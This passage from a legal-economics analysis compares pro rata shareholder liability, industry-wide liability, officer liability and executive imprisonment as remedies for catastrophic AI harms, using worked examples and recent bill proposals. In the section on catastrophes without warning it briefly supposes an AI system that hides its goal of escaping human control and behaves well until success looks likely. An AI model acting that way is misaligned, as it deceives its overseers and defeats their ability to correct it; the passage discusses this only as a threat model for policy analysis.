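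Weil also argues that juries' errors do little harm if they are as likely to be too high as too low, but this is true only when shareholders can pay the full award. Suppose the correct award is $10 trillion, which is also the most shareholders can pay. If half of juries would award $5 trillion and half $15 trillion, the average award would be correct, but victims could collect only $10 trillion of the larger award, so they would receive $7.5 trillion on average.

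The ceiling also weakens the formula's protection against developers who prevent near misses without making catastrophe less likely. If a developer halves the chance of a near miss and changes nothing else, C<sub>T</sub> halves and the award doubles to $20 trillion, which in principle keeps the developer's expected payment at $100 billion. But victims can still collect only $10 trillion, so the expected payment falls to $50 billion.

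A company could also avoid liability by concealing a near miss. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harms, which is especially troubling when outsiders rely on developers for most of what they know about the risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose, but these would not deter a company if liability for the near miss could already take everything it and its shareholders owned.

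### Catastrophes without warning

Some catastrophes may have no near misses. An AI system with the goal of escaping human control might behave well until it estimated a high chance of success. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely, because victims could not collect enough after the catastrophe.

Weil expects near misses to expose some dangerous AI systems, because those systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe or pursue only a narrow goal, such as finishing a drug trial. Liability can make developers more careful even if no near miss happens, as long as they expect near misses and want to avoid paying damages. But a developer doesn't have this incentive if it is confident that its system will either behave safely or cause a full catastrophe. For those cases, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as governments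 do for medicines.

Chen's economic model supports part of this view. In it, making developers pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can increase welfare. But when research can target extreme risks specifically, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation that limits those risks may do better.

### Making rival developers pay

In 2025 Friedman proposed that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the rest of the industry would owe the remainder. The idea comes from state insurance guaranty associations, which make other insurers contribute when one fails. Riskier companies would owe more, under a formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. Tsalidis's model bill is narrower, because it shares liability only among developers that contributed to the harmful AI model.

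Suppose the developer in the example has four equally risky rivals, each with $1 trillion. After the $100 trillion disaster, victims would collect $5 trillion from the industry, compared with $10 trillion from the developer and its shareholders under the pro rata rule. The two sources overlap, since Alphabet develops its own models and owns part of Anthropic, and many index funds own shares in several developers. Weil argues that suing programmers and operators as well as the company would increase the most that victims can collect by less than tenfold. Here, adding the rivals increases it fivefold.

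The two rules also give the incentive to different people. Under Friedman's rule, the developer's own owners can still lose only $1 trillion, so halving the risk cuts their expected loss, and that of each rival, by $500 million. They would not buy a $2 billion precaution that halved the risk, although it would save the five companies $2.5 billion in total, unless the rivals pressured them or helped to pay. Under the pro rata rule, the same precaution saves the developer's owners $5 billion, so they would have reason to buy it without any agreement with competitors.

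Friedman's formula rewards a rival for being safer only if the industry can pay for all the damage. The rivals would together owe $2 trillion after a $3 trillion disaster, and a safer one would owe less. But each rival, however safe, would lose everything after a $100 trillion disaster.

Friedman would usually make the company responsible for the harm use up its own money before its rivals pay, so that it has at least as much reason to take care as it does now. But the company's failure might interrupt valuable safety research or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. Friedman therefore considers making rivals pay earlier, perhaps as a loan. If they started paying after the first $500 billion and were never repaid, the responsible company's owners would take into account only half as much of the risk as they do under limited liability.

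### Rivals or shareholders as monitors

Rival developers understand one another's technology far better than most shareholders do. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects these developers to agree on safety standards, share tools for controlling AI systems, or insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A company that invents a safety tool usually captures little of its value to others, but under Friedman's rule, giving the tool away would reduce the company's own expected liability. A shareholder with stakes in several developers would have a similar reason to want them to share it.

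Competition makes this monitoring difficult. A developer may not want rivals to inspect its unreleased models, and rivals could use a safety agreement to slow it down or divide the market. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether cooperation on safety is legal, but too broad an exemption could protect a cartel.

Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. Companies insured by the industry's mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout's later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, recommends a specialised insurer for AI catastrophes, ideally a mutual of the major developers.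 Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the mutual would probably not form without a legal mandate. Nuclear utilities had less reason to mistrust one another than AI developers do, since most served separate regions and weren't racing to release a new product.

Shareholders know less but have more direct power, through their votes, the price of capital and, if they are also suppliers, as Amazon is, their contracts. The institute's warnings, too, worked through the utility's board and the regulator. But the institute took such warnings outside the utility's management only in exceptional cases, so investors would seldom have seen them. For inspections by rivals to affect share prices, the inspectors would have to publish their findings, which might make developers less willing to show them anything alarming.

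## Shareholder liability compared with imprisoning executives

Rival inspectors learn mostly what a developer's executives let them see, and the executives may gain nothing by revealing problems. If a disaster follows, the executives lose their jobs and the value of their shares. The threat of prison adds a penalty that does not depend on how much money they, the company or its shareholders have.

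### When fines run out

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that courts should exhaust fines before using prison. If a court can replace part of a prison sentence with a larger fine, it deters the same people at a lower cost to society. Prison becomes useful when the fine needed to deter someone is more than she owns. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise call prison a second-best alternative, and count the prisons themselves, the prisoner's lost time and the extra legal expense among its costs.

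In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) apply this reasoning to employees. A company that must pay for accidents wants careful employees, but it can do little more to a careless one than dismiss her and sue her for her savings. In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if she takes care, which costs her the equivalent of $2,000. The company pays her about $32,000, but nothing if there is an accident. Taking care therefore saves her only about $970 on average, so she doesn't do it, although it would reduce the expected harm by $15,000.

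Suppose the state can also fine her $100,000 that the company could not have collected. The state may be able to do this because it can jail people who do not pay. Taking care now saves her about $4,000, so she does it. The company has to raise her wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $37,000 if the law reduces the company's damages by the amount of the fine. Where even the largest possible fine is too small, the same argument supports prison, provided that prison does not cost society too much.

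In this model the company can pay for all the harm, and only its employees are judgment-proof. The threat of prison helps the owners get employees to take the care the owners already want. The owners of the $1 billion company in the earlier examples do not want the $20 million safety measure, so the threat of prison would have to make executives act against the owners' interests.

### Kraakman's argument against relying on managers

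In a footnote to their 1991 article, Hansmann and Kraakman consider using criminal penalties for executives to make up for limited liability. They accept that such penalties may be necessary for serious offences that outsiders rarely detect. But they think sanctions on individual managers are "far too costly" to replace the company's own liability wholesale, an argument Kraakman had developed in 1984. A manager who faced ruin for her company's accidents might spend too much on safety or, more likely, resign.

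A company with enough money usually protects its managers from damages by insuring them or promising to reimburse them. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, concludes that managers' personal liability for ordinary torts mainly protects the victims of companies with too little money. A manager cannot transfer a prison sentence to an insurer or her company, so the threat of prison is harder to avoid than the threat of damages, but she also cannot pass the risk to anyone better able to bear it.

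### An executive who owns 1% of the company

Suppose an executive owns 1% of the $1 billion company and has enough other money to pay the $90 million she would owe after an accident under the pro rata rule. Her share of the cost of the $20 million safety measure is $200,000. The measure saves her $50,000 under limited liability, so she rejects it, and $500,000 under pro rata liability, so she buys it.

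Now suppose the law keeps limited liability, but she has a 30% chance of going to prison if there is an accident. The measure cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, and therefore her chance of prison from 0.3% to 0.15%. It still leaves her $150,000 worse off in money, so she buys it only if

0.15% × value to her of avoiding prison > $150,000.

Avoiding prison must be worth more than $100 million to her. That is possible for someone who earns $20 million a year, since a five-year sentence would cost her $100 million in pay alone. It is less likely for an executive on a more ordinary salary.

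The table shows how this figure changes with her stake and with the chance of prison after an accident.

| Her fraction of the shares | 5% chance of prison | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $6 million | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 0.1% | $60 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $600 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $9 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

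Prison is therefore more likely to change the decisions of salaried managers who own few shares than those of founders. A large stake does not weaken the deterrent effect of pro rata liability in this way, as long as the owner can pay.

These figures hold only if the chance of prison after an accident is the same whether or not she installed the measure. If the measure would clear her of any crime, installing it removes the whole 0.3% chance, and every figure in the table halves. This is one reason Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence while holding the company strictly liable. Another is that employees who meet the standard never go to prison, so the threat puts little burden on society, though in practice courts will sometimes convict the wrong people. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, finds that an ideal system would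 never have to carry out a punishment if courts had perfect information, but that real courts will have to.

### Paying an executive to take the risk

The company's owners gain $15 million by leaving out the measure. An executive who values avoiding prison at $100 million would want an extra $150,000 for the added risk, which the owners can easily afford. The owners and the executive together would be better off with the measure only if she valued avoiding prison at more than $10 billion.

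The owners would not need a written agreement with the executive, which a prosecutor could use as evidence. A bonus for cutting costs gives her the same reason to leave out the safety measure, as does a larger grant of shares, which moves her down the table. Some people would refuse to risk prison for any amount of money, but the owners can look for someone who would accept the risk.

Under pro rata liability, the owners lose $30 million by leaving out the measure, so they have no reason to pay anyone to omit it. The threat of prison then works as it does in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where owners and the state want the same thing from the executive.

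### Larger harms and too much caution

A second measure might reduce the harm from each accident from $10 billion to $2 billion without preventing any. This would be worth $80 million to the owners under the pro rata rule but nothing under limited liability, since an accident of either size bankrupts the company. It might also matter little to an executive who fears prison, since she could be imprisoned after either. Judges can give longer sentences for greater harm, but someone who already expects twenty years in prison has little more to lose if ten times as many people die.

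Prison has an advantage over shareholder liability when shareholders are already ruined. Executives can still lose their freedom, so they have a reason not to gamble on a dangerous project to save the company.

The threat of prison can also produce too much care. Suppose three executives each value avoiding prison at $100 million and would face a 30% chance of it after an accident. One who owns 0.1% of the shares would spend up to $155 million of the company's money to halve the risk of an accident. One with 1% would spend up to $20 million, and a founder with 15% only $6 million. Halving the risk is worth $50 million to society, so the first executive would spend far too much and the founder far too little. Under the pro rata rule, each would spend up to $50 million if she could pay her assessment and cared only about average costs.

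Mistakes by courts make excessive caution worse. Polinsky and Shavell warn that an employee who might go to prison despite having taken enough care will take too much, or avoid work that is useful to society and profitable for the company. This effect is stronger for employees who are more averse to risk.

### What a prosecutor must prove

Victims who sue a company must normally show that their claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a crime, and usually what she knew or intended. A few American doctrines let courts convict supervisors who failed to prevent an offence, but they are narrow and controversial.

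In a large company, the managers who postponed a repair may not have understood the danger, and the engineer who understood it may not have known about the delay. Kraakman cites this kind of difficulty in assigning blame as a reason to sue companies rather than employees. An outsider may find it extremely expensive to work out which employee caused an accident, even when one of them clearly did, but the company may be able to find out and discipline her.

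A company may prefer not to look for wrongdoing by its staff. Kraakman describes work by Jennifer Arlen showing that monitoring staff can deter wrongdoing but also makes a court more likely to hold the company liable. If the second effect is larger, the company monitors too little. Pro rata liability could strengthen the incentive not to monitor, because in the plant example the owners would lose up to $10 billion instead of $1 billion if the truth came out.

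Prison can deter cover-ups in a way that assessments cannot, because a successful cover-up benefits mainly the shareholders, while the executive who orders it risks her own freedom. Destroying the results of a safety test is a good example of the serious, hidden offence for which Hansmann and Kraakman would keep criminal penalties.

Criminal law can also punish conduct before anyone is hurt. Suppose running the plant without the $20 million measure is itself a crime, inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering it, and discovery leads to prison 30% of the time. Leaving out the measure then adds 1.5 percentage points to the executive's chance of prison, ten times as much as when prison follows only an accident. The executive who owns 1% would buy the measure if avoiding prison were worth more than $10 million to her, instead of $100 million. But lawmakers or regulators must know beforehand which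 measures to require, whereas liability for damages lets the company decide which to take.

### Victims, costs and evasion

Imprisoning an executive does not compensate the victims. If the executive with 1% of the shares pays her $90 million assessment, the victims gain what she loses, minus the cost of collecting it. If she goes to prison instead, she loses her freedom, the public loses her work and pays for her imprisonment, and the victims of the $10 billion accident still share $1 billion.

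The two remedies also fail against different people. Shareholders can avoid liability by selling their shares to investors abroad or to high rollers. An executive cannot sell her criminal responsibility, but she may avoid prison by leaving dangerous decisions to subordinates, discouraging anyone from sending her alarming reports, or living in a country that will not extradite her. A high roller who runs her own chemical plant has little for victims to collect, but she has as much freedom to lose as a rich owner. Prison is therefore a threat to some of the owners against whom pro rata liability is weakest.

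### Making officers pay damages

Civil liability for officers, the people who run a company day to day, falls between shareholder liability and imprisonment. It applies to the decision-makers, as prison does, but they pay damages instead of serving time.

In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, Glynn (2004) proposes making a company's highest-ranking officers liable for torts that its assets and insurance cannot cover, even if the officers did nothing wrong themselves. Courts already make employers pay for harm done by employees whose work they direct, and Glynn thinks courts could extend this rule to top officers without new legislation. Shareholders would keep limited liability, which Glynn thinks is politically hopeless to repeal. Owners could not escape the rule by rearranging their shares, because every company has at least one person at the top.

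Glynn expects the officers to make their companies take care and buy insurance. Officers know the risks better than small shareholders do and can bargain with insurers, customers and investors over who should bear them.

Hansmann and Kraakman agree that this could work for smaller companies that can insure their expected losses. For very large or uninsurable harms, they expect officers to resign, or to spend too much or too little on safety. An officer might agree to run extremely dangerous operations for a very high salary because she could never pay for the resulting harm.

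For the $1 billion company, paying such an officer could cost far less than insurance. Suppose its chief executive has $50 million besides her shares. The 1% chance of losing it costs her $500,000 on average, while insuring the full $9 billion of excess damages would cost the company at least $90 million. Even if she wanted ten times her average loss, or $5 million, for the risk of being ruined, the owners would save at least $85 million by paying her instead of buying the insurance.

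Glynn responds to the worry that executives would become too cautious by pointing out that top executives are now very well paid, can change jobs more easily than a generation ago, and have pay packages that encourage risk-taking. This weakens Hansmann and Kraakman's objection about excessive caution, but it strengthens the other half of their objection, that companies could pay executives to take the risk, because people who mind risk less will take it for less money.

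A milder rule would hold officers liable only if they failed to buy adequate insurance for the company. Hansmann and Kraakman see a problem with this rule too. If it excuses officers when nobody sells the insurance, it changes nothing for the companies most likely to cause enormous harm. If it does not, some companies will have to close, and others may buy so much cover that they take less care.

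Hill and Painter (2010), in *Berle's Vision Beyond Shareholder Interests*, propose making bankers' personal liability grow with their pay. Banks would pay their most highly paid staff anything above $1 million a year in assessable stock. If the bank failed, each banker would owe its creditors the book value of her shares when issued, but could keep $1 million of her wealth. Alternatively, anyone earning over $3 million would have to become a partner in the bank, personally liable for some of its debts.

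Most American investment banks were partnerships until the 1980s. Hill and Painter report that it often took many years to become a partner, because the existing partners had to be willing to risk everything they owned on the new one, and that the partners decided together on large risks. The proposal for assessable stock also partly answers the objection about high salaries, since a bank that paid someone more to take risks would increase what she could lose. But liability tied to pay is small compared with a $9 billion shortfall.

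Making officers and directors liable may also have little effect in practice. German law holds them liable without limit for ordinary carelessness, and they must prove they were careful. Wagner, in *Officers' and Directors' Liability Under German Law*, calls the system a Potemkin village because insurance and weak enforcement offset its strictness. *Outside Director Liability* finds that directors from outside the company have rarely paid with their own money, in the United States or elsewhere. Whenever something threatened this arrangement, markets and politicians restored it. Glynn's rule might meet the same resistance, even if it is easier to adopt than shareholder liability.

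### A developer with a dominant founder, and one without

Suppose two frontier AI developers each have $1 trillion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Each could halve that chance with a $1 billion precaution, which would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion but save its owners only $500 million under limited liability.

A founder runs the first developer, owns 40% of it and has $100 billion in other wealth. The second developer has thousands of owners and a hired chief executive who holds 0.001% of the shares, worth $10 million, and could pay a $40 million assessment. The last row of the table assumes a 30% chance of prison after a disaster.

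| | Founder | Hired chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Her part of the precaution's cost | $400 million | $10,000 |
| Her saving under limited liability | $200 million | $5,000 |
| Her saving under pro rata liability | $250 million | $25,000 |
| What avoiding prison must be worth to her, if limited liability stays | About $1.3 trillion | About $33 million |

The founder would not take the precaution under either remedy. Pro rata liability adds little deterrence because she would owe $1.6 trillion but could pay only $100 billion, which a rule aimed at controllers would also take. The threat of prison would deter her little because the disaster is unlikely and the precaution costs her so much. Even if conviction were certain, she would take the precaution only if avoiding prison were worth at least $400 billion to her.

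Pro rata liability would, however, change what the other shareholders want. The precaution costs them $600 million. Under limited liability it saves them only $300 million, so they agree with the founder to do without it. Under pro rata liability it would save them $1.5 billion if they can pay their full share of the damages. When the founder next needs to raise money, investors would have a strong reason to make the precaution a condition of investing.

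A founder who is certain that her model is safe will ignore the threat of prison, however long the sentence. Outside shareholders may doubt her and pay less for the shares.

The hired chief executive has reason to take the precaution under either remedy. The main difficulty with using prison at her company is likely to be proof. Dozens of people may have tested the model, argued about the results and approved its release, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular one of them was guilty.

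The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company, so pro rata liability would affect them only through its investors. The threat of prison would affect them directly. But trustees who gain nothing from a new model and could go to prison for it might refuse to approve useful models, or refuse to serve.

### Criminal penalties in AI bills

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026, would make individuals liable to up to 20 years in prison. Its sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and companies that broke the ban or the pause would face a "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats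 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

The crime would be attempting to break or get around the ban or the pause, whether or not anyone was harmed. This avoids the weakness of a threat that takes effect only after a rare disaster, and it could work even against a risk of extinction, which would leave no courts to punish anyone. It would not punish an executive who obeyed the pause but left an existing model poorly protected against theft. The summary mentions no compensation for victims.

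Executives might also struggle to tell which systems the ban covers. It applies to any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An executive who risked 20 years in prison would probably avoid building anything close to that definition. Supporters of the ban may want this, but it could also discourage work on systems that the bill is meant to allow.

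Other AI measures are less relevant to unpaid damages. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would make companies criminally liable for giving minors access to AI companions that solicit or produce sexually explicit content. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Incident reports could help victims and prosecutors show what executives knew and when.

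### Using both remedies

Shavell argues that the law should use monetary sanctions before prison, which suggests making shareholders pay more before imprisoning executives. Limited liability leaves most of the shareholders' money untouched, so imprisoning executives to make up for it uses the more expensive sanction while the cheaper one is still available. The comparison is complicated because shareholders and executives are different people, but what shareholders stand to lose also affects what they ask executives to do.

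Each remedy can make the other more effective. Suppose victims can collect only a quarter of the excess damages from every shareholder. The $20 million measure then saves the owners about $16 million, still less than it costs. The executive with 1% of the shares loses $37,500 by installing it, instead of $150,000. If she faces a 30% chance of prison after an accident, she will install it if avoiding prison is worth more than $25 million to her, a quarter of the earlier figure. The owners would also gain less by paying her to leave it out.

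Under unlimited liability, shareholders owe the damages even if prosecutors cannot convict anyone. Executives still risk prison when courts cannot collect from the shareholders, although the shareholders can pay them to accept that risk.

Punishing both a company and its employees does not usually count the same harm twice. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's damages when employees are punished for every accident, because the company already pays for that risk through higher wages. If the law punishes only careless employees, and most employees are careful, the company should pay for the full harm.

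They also find no benefit in making the company pay more than is needed for it to take into account all the harm it does. At that level, it would already be doing everything it could to make its employees careful, and larger damages would give it no new way to discipline them. If pro rata liability made the owners bear the whole harm and executives were still careless, the remedy would have to be a stronger sanction on the executives themselves.
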